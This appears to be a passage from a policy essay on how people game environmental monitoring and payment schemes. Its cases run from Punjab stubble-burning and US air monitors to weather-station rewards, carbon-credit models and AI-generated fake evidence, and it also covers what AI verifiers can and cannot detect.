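Satellites can also miss fires because their resolution is too coarse. *Why satellites may be undercounting Punjab's farm fires* (Rafiuddin, Ignatious and Rishikesh, 2025) describes a check of 74 square kilometres of Punjab against detailed commercial images. The images showed 169 fires over two days, while the official sensors had detected seven. Late burning probably wasn't the reason, because the images dated from November 2020, when fires still peaked around midday. A VIIRS pixel covers 14 hectares, while the average farm in Punjab covers four, so several fires can count as one and a small fire may not register at all.

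This undercount makes the official number too low every year, but it can't make the number fall unless fires have become smaller. They may have, since some farmers now remove most of the straw and burn only what remains, or gather it into one heap first.

Burn scars last longer than flames, so they are harder to hide, but burnt-area maps still miss some. Sentinel-2 passes once every five days, and a farmer who ploughs soon after burning can erase the scar before the next pass. Rafiuddin and colleagues estimate that their Sentinel-2 method is about 75% accurate. Researchers must also choose how dark a field has to be to count as burnt, and *Does Adoption of Zero Tillage Reduce Crop Residue Burning?* (2025) tests such thresholds against farmers' survey answers. If farmers have learned to plough sooner, burnt area has fallen by less than iFOREST's maps suggest.

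### Paying farmers not to burn

In 2019, Jack, Jayachandran, Kala and Pande ran a randomised trial with 1,668 farmers in 171 villages in Punjab to test whether a reward would work better than a ban. They chose farmers whose equipment suggested that they had burned crop residue the year before, so that fewer payments would go to farmers who wouldn't have burned it anyway.

The researchers assigned each village at random to one of three groups. Farmers in the standard group could earn 800 rupees (about $10) an acre, or 1,600 in some villages, after an inspector confirmed that they had burned nothing. In the upfront group the total was always 800 rupees, but farmers received a quarter or half of it a few days after signing and could keep that part even if they burned. Farmers in the third group received no offer.

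| Group | Villages | Paid after signing (rupees per acre) | Paid after inspection (rupees per acre) | Farmers who complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58 | 0 | 800 or 1,600 | 8.5% |
| Upfront | 62 | 200 or 400 | 600 or 400 | 18% |
| No offer | 51 | – | – | – |

Inspectors had to arrive after the farmer had cleared the stubble, when it could no longer be burned, but before ploughing hid the evidence. This left only a few days, which differed from farm to farm, so the researchers asked farmers to call when they had cleared their fields, at least four days before sowing. Inspectors then walked onto each plot and looked for ash, charred roots and scorched leaves at the edges. A farmer with even one burned plot lost the whole payment.

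These visits determined who got paid, but they couldn't be used to measure how much burning the contracts prevented, because most farmers never called and the third group had no reason to. The researchers estimated that from satellite images of every farm. One set had pixels 3 metres wide and a new image every two or three days. The other was coarser but included infrared light, which helps distinguish burned soil from bare soil. They trained a machine-learning model on 681 plots that staff had inspected. The model scored each pixel from 0 to 1, and the researchers classed a plot as burned if its average score passed a threshold. These classifications were right 82% of the time.

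The share of farmers who burned nothing was about 8 percentage points higher in the upfront group than in the villages with no offer. Jack and colleagues describe this as an 85% increase, which implies that only about 9% of farmers with no offer did not burn. The standard contract had no detectable effect. In that group, 8.5% of farmers complied and collected the money, about the same share as would have left their fields unburned anyway, so the payments seem to have gone to people who had no intention of burning.

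This result was a failure of additionality, not cheating. The farmers did what the contract asked, and the inspectors checked it properly. But the standard payment of 800 rupees didn't cover the 1,000-rupee cost of hiring a baler, so it attracted mainly farmers who already had a reason not to burn. A public scheme open to everyone would probably pay even more such farmers, because it wouldn't screen for likely burners.

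Money alone doesn't explain the difference, because farmers offered 1,600 rupees afterwards complied less often than those offered 800 with part of it upfront, though the trial was too small to compare individual contracts reliably. Distrust may have been part of the problem. Only 13% of farmers said they entirely trusted the government, and 7% said the same of charities and similar groups. Farmers in the upfront group were 7 percentage points more likely to believe the second payment would come. But if trust were the main reason, the upfront contract should have worked better for the farmers who were most distrustful at the start, and it did not noticeably do so.

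Under the upfront contract, about 72% of farmers signed and 18% complied, so roughly three in four signatories kept the first payment without earning the second. Even so, preventing an acre of burning cost about 4,050 rupees ($51), no more than under the standard contract, although the standard contract's estimate was very uncertain. In the final version of the paper, Jack and colleagues put the cost at $3,600 to $5,400 per life saved.

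A larger scheme would struggle to send an inspector to every field, but relying on the satellite model instead could mean paying many farmers who had burned. Suppose 100 plots are in the scheme, farmers burn 90 of them, and the model misclassifies 18% of both burned and unburned plots. It would pass about 16 of the burned plots and 8 of the 10 unburned ones, so two-thirds of the payments would go to farmers who had burned. The trial could tolerate such errors because it used the same model to compare groups, but each farmer's payment would depend on the result for their own plot.

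### Air monitors that run one day in six

In the United States, the Clean Air Act requires counties to keep airborne particles below a national limit. Many of the monitors that check this collect particles on a filter that staff have to change by hand, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets some of them run only one day in six. The EPA publishes each year's dates in advance, so anyone can find out which days those monitors will be off.

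*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) compares satellite measurements of haze on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so little besides the monitoring schedule could explain the difference. There was no gap around monitors that ran every day. At 490 sites that closed, a gap of about 2.1% disappeared afterwards, although the calendar still showed when those monitors would have run.

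The gap was widest when local governments had the most to lose. It exceeded 7% when the previous month's average had been above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, and there was no gap when the air had been clean. A county that breaks the limit faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal money for roads.

If ground-level particles follow the same pattern as the haze, a 7% gap makes the average reading about 5.5% too low. A county that maintained that gap all year could report 14.5 micrograms, below the limit, while its true average was 15.3. Few counties could have done this, since the gap was usually much smaller.

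Local governments seem to have been involved. When they expect dirty air, they can issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that a warning was about 10% more likely to begin on a monitored day, which would account for around 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Factories probably contributed too, as the gap tended to be large in places with many wood-product manufacturers, which often run below full capacity and can presumably cut back for a day.

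Unlike burning stubble at 5pm, this behaviour may have done a little good. When a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days it would have run and hardly changed on the others, which suggests that cities had been cleaning the air on monitored days without making it dirtier on the rest. But the behaviour also did harm, because the readings made the air look cleaner than it usually was and may have spared some counties from having to clean it up properly.

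An operator can also create a gap in the data by turning the monitor off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors for shutdowns that coincided with local pollution warnings. They found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. A missing reading is easier to excuse than a false one because monitors sometimes break down.

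Zou's haze data came from MODIS, the same type of sensor that farmers in Punjab seem to avoid. It also passes over the United States at a fixed time, about 10:30am. It worked as a check there because no county's penalties depended on its readings, so nobody had a reason to clean the air when it passed over.

### What watching more often would fix

Continuous observation removes the advantage of choosing the right hour or day. Switching an American monitor from one day in six to every day would cost about $20,000 a year, or $12 million for all 600 or so sites. Monitoring one day in three may achieve much of the same effect for less. Zou found no significant gap overall at sites on that schedule, though he did find one at those far from any daily monitor.

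In Punjab the choice is harder, because the satellites that observe all day can't tell one farm from another. An official could learn that something burned at 5pm without knowing which farmer to fine or refuse payment. Detailed commercial images could identify the field, but Rafiuddin and colleagues estimate that daily coverage of a whole state for a month would cost more than $1 million. That is a lot for a body that only counts fires, but a payment scheme could afford it more easily. Farmers burned about 4 million acres of Punjab's rice fields in 2018, and paying $10 an acre to prevent that would cost about $40 million. Cloud and thick smoke would still hide some fires.

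In October 2026 the central government told states to watch for fires after 3pm, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre issues instructions for states to monitor stubble burning after 3pm* (2026). If the new hours also end at a fixed time, farmers can wait until monitoring stops. Drones are less predictable, and the air quality commission had already asked Punjab and Haryana to buy them, partly because satellite data usually arrive a day late, when the fire is out (Bajwa, *CAQM asks Punjab, Haryana to procure drones*, 2026). Punjab's official count for 2026 then rose 41% to 7,206, according to Hindustan Times' *Punjab logs highest number of farm fires with 41% hike* (2026). As long as the count depends on the hour of burning, it can rise because farmers burned more or because they burned earlier.

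Unpredictable checks cost less than continuous ones, but they work only if the people being monitored can't learn the schedule. The EPA could choose its monitoring days at random, but the local agencies that run many of the monitors and issue the warnings would still need to know the dates to change the filters.

Neither kind of check would have made the standard contract in Punjab work. Inspectors there visited at the right time and reached the right answer, but the payments had no effect on burning. The researchers found this out only because they had also measured burning in 51 villages where nobody was offered payment.

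## What an AI verifier can and cannot detect

Supporters of AI verification argue that software can do most of an inspector's work and make gaming harder, because it checks every claim instead of a sample, compares many sources and costs little per check. *Using AI and satellites to verify climate benefits of forests*, from the Stanford Woods Institute for the Environment, presents this case and describes carbon maps with 30-metre detail that agree well with trusted field and satellite data. In it, a Microsoft sustainability executive says such tools can lower costs and open carbon markets to more sellers.

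An AI verifier that checks every claim will cover those that an inspector never gets round to. It can't supply data that nobody collected, so a program that reads every satellite image of Punjab will still miss a fire that burns between passes. It might help against baseline inflation. For example, software could have searched the meter data from Britain's Demand Flexibility Service for homes whose electricity use jumped only in the hours before an event. But it would also have flagged people who charged their cars early, as the grid operator wanted.

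Comparing sources is most useful against sensor spoofing, because a cheat has to make several false readings agree. The sources must be independent, though, and the six air monitors in Linfen were not. Neither advantage helps much against manufactured harm, because the claim is true and every source confirms it.

Low cost matters because part of the price of a check is the same for small and large farms. *Learning Principal-Agent Contracts for Equitable Smallholder Carbon Farming under Moral Hazard* (Bharadwaj and Narahari, 2026) simulates a company that pays farmers to store carbon in soil and sells the credits. On large farms, adoption reached 87.7% of what it would have been if farmers had sold directly to the carbon market with the same verification costs, but on smallholdings it reached only 8.2%. The gap disappeared when verification costs were strictly proportional to a farm's area.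 A satellite check with almost no fixed cost could therefore bring in many farmers whom current schemes leave out. But it would have to judge small plots one at a time, which gives a model's errors less chance to average out.

### Paying weather stations for their effect on a forecast

WeatherXM pays its station owners for complete and plausible data, whether or not the data improve anyone's forecast. In *Calibrating Attribution Proxies for Reward Allocation in Participatory Weather Sensing*, Ballandies, Chiu and Tessone (2026) tested a different rule, which bases an owner's pay on how strongly an AI forecasting model responds to data from their location. Ballandies and Chiu co-founded WiHi and may receive tokens if it ever issues any, but their results on cheating are unfavorable to the method.

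The two models they used, FourCastNet and SFNO, take in a grid of current temperatures, winds and pressures and calculate the weather six hours later. Researchers can work backwards through that calculation from, say, the forecast temperature in Zurich, and find how much it would change if one input at one grid point changed slightly. This quantity is called the gradient. The simplest score for a reading is

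score = (reading − long-run average) × gradient

Suppose a place averages 15°C, its station reports 20°C, and each extra degree there raises the Zurich forecast by 0.02 degrees. The score is 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. A slower version averages the gradient over many steps between the long-run average and the reading. The researchers ignore minus signs, add up the scores for all the variables at a location, and divide a fixed budget in proportion:

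payment = budget × (station's score ÷ total of all stations' scores)

The score measures how much the data change the forecast, but not whether they improve it, because payment is due before anyone knows what the weather will be. To see how much this mattered, the researchers altered the data around each of 468 points in Europe and compared the resulting forecasts with the actual weather. By that standard, paying by score misdirected 33% to 36% of the budget, compared with 47% to 55% when stations nearer the forecast location were paid more and 61% to 72% when every station was paid the same.

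From a hypothetical budget of $10,000 a month, the top station would receive $1,397 on average and the median station $7.88. A cheat would therefore want to appear close to the city in the forecast.

### Exaggerated weather and average weather

The researchers simulated 3,700 attacks by one, three or five dishonest stations. In most of them, the stations exaggerated how far their readings were from average. For example, if the temperature was 5 degrees above average, a station exaggerating by 50% reported 7.5 degrees above. Exaggerating by 10% to 50% raised a station's score by only 0.3% to 4.6% on average, probably because the score combines many variables and the attackers changed only some of them.

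The researchers could detect exaggeration when they had stations' earlier scores and ranked stations by how much their scores had risen. With SFNO, a cheat always appeared among the five most suspicious stations, and with FourCastNet this happened in 58% to 83% of cases. Without earlier scores, all seven methods performed close to chance, so a station that exaggerated from its first day would probably go undetected. Even when the top-five list includes a cheat, a second check is needed because the other four stations may be honest.

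In 160 of the attacks, the dishonest stations reported the long-run average, which anyone can look up without running a station. These cheats earned 94% of an honest station's reward with FourCastNet and 86% with SFNO. The methods that caught exaggeration never caught them. Another method flagged stations that reported nothing unusual while the places around them did. With SFNO, it ranked a cheat in the top five in 82.8% of cases, but it was not reliable with FourCastNet.

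The 86% and 94% seem odd because the formula gives a score of zero to any reading that equals the long-run average. The experiment used grids of weather data that forecasters had already assembled from many instruments, rather than real stations. The rest of the score presumably came from other variables at the same grid point, such as high-altitude winds, which a garden station doesn't measure. If this explanation is right, the rule pays honest owners largely for being in a useful place, and a cheat would gain more by faking a location than a temperature.

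If an honest operator's station earns 50 cents a day, a cheat with no station earns 43 to 47 cents from the start. Ballandies and colleagues conclude that a network using their score would still need deposits or identity checks. They did not test groups of stations submitting coordinated false data, or invented weather more realistic than the average.

### Paying people to agree with their neighbours

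A network can also set payments by comparing neighbours' reports. The simplest rule pays an owner a fixed sum whenever their report matches a randomly chosen owner's, but this can reward lying. Suppose stations report pollution as low, medium or high, and 70% of past reports were low, 20% medium and 10% high. One owner's sensor shows high. Pollution varies from street to street, so the owner thinks a neighbour has a 45% chance of reporting low, 25% medium and 30% high. If a match pays $1, the owner earns the most on average by reporting low.

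Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, proposed paying more for agreement on rare values:

payment = $1 ÷ (share of past reports with that value), if the neighbour agrees

| Report | Share of past reports | Chance that the neighbour agrees | Payment for agreement | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 45% | $1.43 | $0.64 |
| Medium | 20% | 25% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
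| High (true) | 10% | 30% | $10.00 | $3.00 |

Reporting high now pays best, because the rule rewards the value whose chance rose by the largest proportion. The owner's reading tripled the chance of a neighbour reporting high, from 10% to 30%, raised the chance of medium by only a quarter, and made low less likely. Faltings and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium when the value whose chance rises most is always the one the owner saw, and when owners' expectations before looking at their sensors are close to the published shares. In this equilibrium, nobody gains by lying if the others are honest.

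Someone without a sensor, who knows only the published shares, would earn $1 on average from any report. For example, reporting low gives a 70% chance of $1.43. The network can subtract $1 from every payment, so that uninformed guesses earn nothing on average while honest owners still profit. Owners whose neighbours disagree would then owe $1, which the network could take from a deposit. This would remove most of the reward for reporting long-run averages, although a cheat who copied a good public forecast could still earn something.

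An owner's payment depends on what the neighbours report. If every neighbour reports high regardless of the air, an honest owner who reports low never matches a neighbour and earns nothing. The others collect $10 each until the published shares reflect their reports. In simulations based on real pollution measurements, Faltings and colleagues found that gaming an adapted version of the rule required collusion by a majority.

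A smaller group can still make lying pay more than telling the truth while the published shares are out of date. Suppose 10% of neighbours always report high. An owner whose sensor shows low thinks an honest neighbour has an 80% chance of reporting low and a 6% chance of reporting high. The owner then earns $1.54 on average for reporting high, but only $1.03 for truthfully reporting low. Once the network updates the shares to 63% low and 19% high, the average falls to 81 cents for reporting high and rises to $1.14 for reporting low.

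Other rules have similar limits. If a network uses the median report as its estimate, honest reporting remains an equilibrium as long as no coalition includes more than half the participants, according to *Promoting Truthful Behaviour in Participatory-Sensing Mechanisms* (2015). If all participants can collude and share the proceeds, no payment rule works, because the group will send whichever reports pay most, as *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) explains.

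A trusted station can help when owners act separately. In *Incentive-Compatible Recovery from Manipulated Signals, with Applications to Decentralized Physical Infrastructure*, Milionis, Ernstberger and colleagues (2025) designed a rule that makes honesty the only equilibrium if there is some chance that one observer, such as a station run by the network, is honest no matter what. They also showed that such rules generally can't resist collusion. One person who owns several of the stations being compared can coordinate their reports without anyone else's help, so the network would have to restrict who can join or find some other way to tell owners apart.

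People also may not respond to these payments as the theory predicts. In an experiment in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016), participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, told the truth more often for a fixed fee than for payments based on other people's reports. But the task took little effort, and nobody had told the participants that they couldn't expect to earn more by lying if the others were honest, which a network could explain to its station owners.

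### How WeatherXM checks its stations

WeatherXM's own checks are simpler, and people do some of the work. Its *General QoD Description (OBC-SQC, ISD, SPV)* covers the checks on data and installation, and its *Proof of Location (PoL)* covers the checks on location. The last column of the table gives examples of what could get past each check.

| Check | What it examines | Purpose | What could get past it |
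|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | Whether a value is within the sensor's limits | Finding broken sensors | Any false value within the limits |
| Self-check | Flat lines, sudden jumps and gaps in the station's own data | Finding faults and poor sites | Invented data that vary smoothly |
| Indoor detector | Sunlight compared with the theoretical value for the place and date, plus temperature, wind and humidity | Finding stations kept indoors | Many poor outdoor sites |
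| Location check | Location data that the station sends | Confirming where a station is and discouraging moves | A false location signal |
| Photographs | Views to the north, east, south and west | Finding obstacles, short masts and missing parts | Changes after the owner takes the photographs |

The self-check flags temperature changes of more than 3°C in a minute as unrealistic. It also flags long periods with no wind, which can mean that a building is sheltering the station or that the wind sensor has frozen. The indoor detector uses data from the past week and should catch an owner who keeps 100 stations in one garage, because their light sensors would record hardly any sun. WeatherXM acknowledges that it finds only a small subset of badly placed stations. An owner who moves a station normally earns nothing for seven days, though WeatherXM has temporarily cut this to two.

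Staff score the photographs from 0 to 1. In February 2026, token holders approved WeatherXM's *WIP-004*, which made the score part of the reward:

daily reward = base reward × data quality × (0.5 + 0.5 × photo score)

An owner with perfect data and no photographs receives half the base reward. To prevent false photographs, the proposal relies on several camera angles, object recognition software, checks on the image files and spot checks by reviewers. Honest owners can still lose money. WeatherXM's *Station Photo Verification (SPV)* gives the example of a station that may be perfectly installed but scores zero because it isn't visible in any of its pictures.

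None of the checks in the table compares a station's readings with those of its neighbours, the only method that caught long-run averages in the weather experiment. *WIP-004* lists another data check, called CQC, but does not explain what it does. According to Ballandies and colleagues, WeatherXM requires owners to buy approved hardware for about $300 to $500, which makes inventing a station more expensive. The checks would be less effective against an owner who installed a station properly, photographed it, and then tampered with its sensors, as officials in Xi'an did when they stuffed cotton into air monitors.

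### Estimating the carbon in a forest or a field

No instrument can directly measure the carbon in a forest. Weighing a tree requires cutting it down, so foresters usually measure its trunk and estimate the weight with a formula. GEDI, a laser instrument in orbit, measures the height and structure of trees in spots about 25 metres across. Researchers use estimates from these spots to train AI models that predict biomass, the dry weight of the vegetation, from satellite images of other areas.

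*Multi-Modal, Multi-Temporal Geospatial Foundation Models Improve Global Above-Ground Biomass Estimation* (Sialelli, Scheibenreif and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose satellite models on this task. The best combination had a typical error of 50.79 tonnes of biomass per hectare compared with the laser estimates. About half of biomass is carbon, and a tonne of carbon makes 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the error amounts to roughly 93 credits per hectare.

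On independent reference plots, grouped into squares 10 kilometres wide, estimates from a version of the model were only 1.18 tonnes too low on average because the errors nearly cancelled out. The typical error for a single square was still 44.79 tonnes. Satellite models tend to overestimate sparse vegetation and underestimate dense forest, where the canopy hides differences in the wood below. A landowner who knows this can predict which way the model will be wrong.

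Local data can make biomass estimates much more accurate. When the researchers trained a model without examples from South Asia, its typical error there was 99 tonnes, compared with 69 when it trained on local examples. The model in *Transferable Above-Ground Biomass (AGB) Estimation Model from Multi-Sensor Data* (2026) explained 11% of the variation in biomass before calibration with local field measurements and up to 82% afterwards, with an error of 15 tonnes per hectare. Lamahewage and Witharana (2026), in *Foundation-Model Earth Representations Enable Regional-Scale Forest Aboveground Biomass Monitoring*, also explained 82% of the variation in the north-eastern United States. They cut their model's average bias by over 70% by using many more years of field data.

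These figures estimate the biomass in one year, but a scheme that pays for growth must measure the change between years. Subtracting one year's estimate from the next removes errors that stay the same every year, but not those that vary. The remaining errors can matter because a forest may gain only a few tonnes a year.

Soil carbon is even harder to verify because most of it is below the surface. Models such as the one in *Digital soil mapping in support of voluntary carbon market programs* (Kellner, Clanton and colleagues, 2025) predict it from climate, terrain and other data. *Multi-Modal Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Network with Mixture of Experts* (2026) also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, so a scheme could pay less where the uncertainty is high.

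Credit certifiers give developers a lot of choice in how they estimate soil carbon. Verra's *Tool for Quantifying Organic Carbon Stocks Using Digital Soil Mapping* allows a wide range of satellite data and peer-reviewed statistical methods, and independent experts help assess their use. Gold Standard's *Soil Organic Carbon (SOC) Model Requirements and Guidelines* (2025) prescribes no particular model and treats models as "black boxes", to be judged by their inputs, outputs and validation. This flexibility is useful because a model that works in Iowa may fail in Kenya, but it also lets a developer try several models and submit the one that yields the most credits.

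### How an unbiased model overpays

A model is unbiased if its errors average to zero. That protects a scheme only if claimants don't choose which results to submit.

Suppose 100 plots each store an extra 5 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The model overestimates the gain by 20 tonnes on half the plots and underestimates it by 20 on the other half, so it estimates a gain of 25 tonnes each for 50 plots and a loss of 15 tonnes each for the rest. Owners whose plots show a loss have no reason to take part.

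| Plots in the scheme | Number of plots | Credits | Tonnes really stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| All plots | 100 | 500 | 500 |
| Only plots with a measured gain | 50 | 1,250 | 250 |

The scheme has issued five credits for each tonne stored on the plots it pays for, even though nobody has lied or tampered with a sensor. Owners can produce this result without understanding the model, as long as they can see its estimates before they join or can leave after a low one. A more accurate model would help. If its errors were only 4 tonnes, it would estimate gains of 9 or 1 tonnes, and every owner would have a reason to take part.

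A scheme can also reduce payments to allow for uncertainty, as Verra (2025) proposed in a consultation draft of its soil tool. A 20% deduction would lower the 1,250 credits to 1,000, which is still four times too many. The deduction would have to account for the owners' choices as well as the model's error.

Choosing among models works the same way. Suppose a developer can choose from several unbiased models, each with a typical error of 10 tonnes per hectare for the whole project, and submits the highest estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the submitted estimate exceeds the true value by the following amounts on average.

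| Models to choose from | Average excess (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 11.6 |
| 8 | 14.2 |

Real models often learn from the same data and make some of the same mistakes, which reduces the excess. If the models share three-quarters of the variance in their errors, these figures halve. Each new model a certifier approves still gives developers another chance of a favourable error, even if the model is as good as the old ones.

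California's forest credits show how much selection can matter, although the bias there came from regional averages and not from AI. The state gives a project most of its credits at the start, for the carbon its forest holds above a baseline. That baseline can't be lower than the average for the project's region and broad forest type. These averages mix kinds of forest that naturally hold very different amounts of carbon, so a developer can earn credits by choosing land with the kinds that hold more than the average.

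*Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) recalculated the averages for 65 projects, using forests with a similar mix of species. It found 30 million excess credits, worth about $410 million, or 29.4% of the credits examined (plausible range 20% to 38%). Some developers may have deliberately sought out carbon-rich forests, but the same pattern could appear if owners of such forests were more likely to apply. The field measurements could have been accurate in either case.

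Schemes can limit selection by fixing the model before anyone sees its results, or by averaging several models. Michigan State University's news site, MSUToday, describes researchers who combined eight models of crops and soil across 12 Midwestern states to avoid the bias that comes from choosing one. A scheme could also measure a whole region, including the farms that did badly. Woodwell Climate Research Center's *A regional approach is essential for high-quality soil carbon credits* says that existing soil models work better at that scale. But a regional result doesn't show which farmer earned the money.

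### What an accurate reading leaves out

Even an error-free verifier would detect only what happened, not why. If two factories each burned 300 tonnes of waste gas, perfect sensors would record the same amount at both, even if one produced the gas while making goods its customers wanted and the other produced it to be paid for burning it.

Software could look for signs of gaming, such as the way output at the HFC-23 factories followed the schedule for earning credits, and give a scheme grounds to investigate. But reviewers found that pattern without AI, and they still had to consider innocent explanations for some of the evidence.

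Baselines raise a similar problem because, as Badgley and colleagues point out, nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the reward. AI may produce a better estimate by finding better comparisons, such as a forest with the same soil, slope and distance from a road. But researchers can't check that estimate against direct measurements, as they can check a biomass model by measuring the trees in a plot.

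A randomised trial comes closest to showing whether a payment changed what farmers did, but it gives only an average. The results from Punjab suggest that roughly half of the farmers who complied with the upfront contract would have left their fields unburned anyway. Their fields looked the same as those of the other farmers who complied, so no satellite or inspector could have identified them.

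## How AI helps people who want to cheat

Claimants can use AI too. Image generators make false evidence cheap, people can learn what a fixed model rewards, and software agents can file claims for their owners. How much any of this helps a cheat depends on what was stopping them before. A false claim pays when

reward × chance of passing > cost of the evidence + penalty × chance of being caught

AI lowers the cost of the evidence, and raises the chance of passing if the verifier can't tell that the evidence is fake.

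### A disputed water award

In November 2025 Khandwa, a district in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, came first in a national campaign to build small water-conservation structures, such as pits that let rain soak into the ground. It had reported 129,046 works and received ₹20 million (about $225,000). The following month the opposition Congress party alleged that officials had won the award with pictures in which they had used AI to make two-foot pits look like wells, according to Deccan Herald's *Congress claims national water conservation award won with AI-images* (2025).

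According to ThePrint's *Madhya Pradesh IAS officers deny using AI-generated images*, the claim began with the newspaper Dainik Bhaskar, which found AI watermarks on pictures it took to be the district's entries. District officials replied that the pictures came from Catch the Rain, a separate government website meant for education. They had found 21 AI-generated images there, said someone might have uploaded them maliciously, and promised action against whoever did.

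India's water ministry said the award entries were in another system, closed to the public, that holds coordinates, geotagged photographs and financial details for every structure. Staff had physically checked at least 1% of the works and reviewed the rest from their desks, according to News On AIR's *Jal Shakti Ministry rejects social media allegations claiming misuse of images* (2025). The fact-checking unit of the government's press office called the allegations fake, according to IANS's *PIB Fact Check dismisses claims of AI-generated images in National Water Awards*.

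Both sides therefore agree that somebody put AI-generated pictures on a government website about water conservation, but nobody has publicly shown that the award entries contained any. The denials don't settle this, because they came from the district that won the award and the government that gave it, and outsiders can't inspect the entries. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1323* records the case as an allegation and a denial.

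Local reporters and opposition politicians alleged that many of the structures existed only on paper, that officials had relabelled old ones as new, and that maps showed ponds on land where crops were growing. *National Water Award Under Cloud* (2025), an article in The AIDEM that is hostile to the government, reports these allegations. If they are true, the district could have won unfairly without using any generated pictures.

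The field checks could help answer this. One percent of the works is about 1,290, so if a tenth of the structures were missing, a random check should have found about 129 missing structures. Officials reported the share of works inspected but not what the inspectors found. At the end of December, The AIDEM reported that no independent inquiry had established wrongdoing or cleared the officials.

The campaign has since grown. According to PIB, the government's press office, districts had reported more than 15 million structures for its second round by July 2026, against a target of 10 million, and physical checks were still under way.

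### When a copied photograph will do

Evidence of generated pictures is firmer in Gurugram, a city near Delhi. In July 2026 its municipal corporation dismissed two contract sanitation workers who had skipped work and sent in AI-made pictures of clean streets with false GPS locations, according to the Telugu newspaper Andhra Jyothy (2026). In October the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported action against a sanitation inspector there for using AI to make it look as though filth had been cleared.

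The two workers were protecting their wages, not earning a bonus, and a dismissal is weaker evidence than a court's finding. But their employer concluded that they had used the pictures as proof of environmental work, and nobody has established that in Khandwa. The case also shows that although a geotag is meant to support a photograph, a person who supplies both can make them agree.

Many cheats don't need AI. Officials in Rajasthan found more than 200,000 suspected cases of photo duplication in one district's rural jobs scheme, according to Webindia123's *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026). Copying a photograph is already free, but a verifier can find copies by comparing pictures. AI can help people avoid this check by generating a different picture each time.

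Suppose someone claims rewards for 1,000 ponds that don't exist. To avoid duplicates, they could photograph 1,000 real ponds belonging to other people, at perhaps $1 each in wages and travel. If a generated picture costs 4 cents, the evidence costs $40 instead of $1,000. A scheme that pays $20 a pond is worth cheating either way, but one that pays 50 cents is worth cheating only with generated pictures. Khandwa's award came to about $1.70 for each structure it reported, so rewards of this size exist. AI probably makes the most difference in schemes whose payments used to be too small to make elaborate fakes profitable.

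Officials can use AI against false evidence too. The Marathi newspaper Prahaar (2026) reports that AI exposed tricks by drain-cleaning contractors in India, whose companies were fined ₹9.25 crore (about $1 million).

### How common fakes are, and who can spot them

The best measurements of AI-assisted cheating come from expense claims and shopping refunds, not environmental schemes. AppZen, which sells software for checking expenses, told the Financial Times in October 2025 that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it had detected that September, compared with none a year earlier. This figure covers only the frauds AppZen caught, so it doesn't show how many claims were false. Some of the cheats may simply have switched from photo-editing software to AI.

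Refund fraud seems to have grown more slowly. Forter, a fraud-prevention company, estimated that the use of AI-altered images in refund claims rose by more than 15% during 2025, according to a Wired report that December. Both companies profit from concern about fakes. Wired also described a Chinese crab seller whose customer sent videos of crabs that had supposedly arrived dead. The seller noticed that the number of males differed between the videos and that one crab had nine legs. Police found that the videos were fabricated and detained the buyer for eight days.

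Most people checking pictures won't know the subject as well as a crab farmer knows crabs. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) analysed about 287,000 judgements from an online quiz run by Microsoft. Participants were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. They did best with portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes, which would include photographs of a pond or a street.

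Microsoft's own detection software was right more than 95% of the time, but a scheme using it would still have a lot of checking to do. Suppose claimants submit 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are AI-made, and the software correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would flag 95 fakes and 495 genuine pictures, so about five in six of the flagged claimants would be honest.

Detectors also do worse on unfamiliar fakes. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra and colleagues, 2025) tested open-source detectors on fakes that circulated online in 2024. On a standard measure of how well they separate real from fake, the image detectors scored 45% lower than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic experts. Image generators have improved since then, so a detector's published accuracy may be a poor guide to how well it would handle next year's claims.

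### Learning what the verifier rewards

A claimant can also change the real thing that the verifier measures. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game. The verifier publishes a decision rule, and each claimant changes the features the rule uses whenever the reward is worth more than the change costs. The verifier tries to choose a rule that stays accurate after claimants react.

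In their model, these changes are all cosmetic because they never affect whether someone deserves to pass. But in an environmental scheme, some changes are what the scheme is meant to pay for. Suppose a scheme pays farmers $100 a field for growing cover crops, which protect the soil over winter. An AI model scores each field from 0 to 100 on a satellite image taken in November, and the pass mark is 60. A proper cover crop costs $8 for each point it adds. Cheap seed that sprouts quickly and dies in the first frost costs $4 a point and does nothing for the soil.

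| Field's starting score | Profit from a proper crop | Profit from cheap seed | What the farmer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | – | – | Changes nothing and collects $100 |
| 50 | $20 | $60 | Sows cheap seed |
| 40 | −$60 | $20 | Sows cheap seed |
| 30 | −$140 | −$20 | Stays out |

The scheme pays two farmers for no real improvement. It also loses a real one, because the farmer who starts at 50 would have grown a proper crop if the cheap seed hadn't been more profitable.

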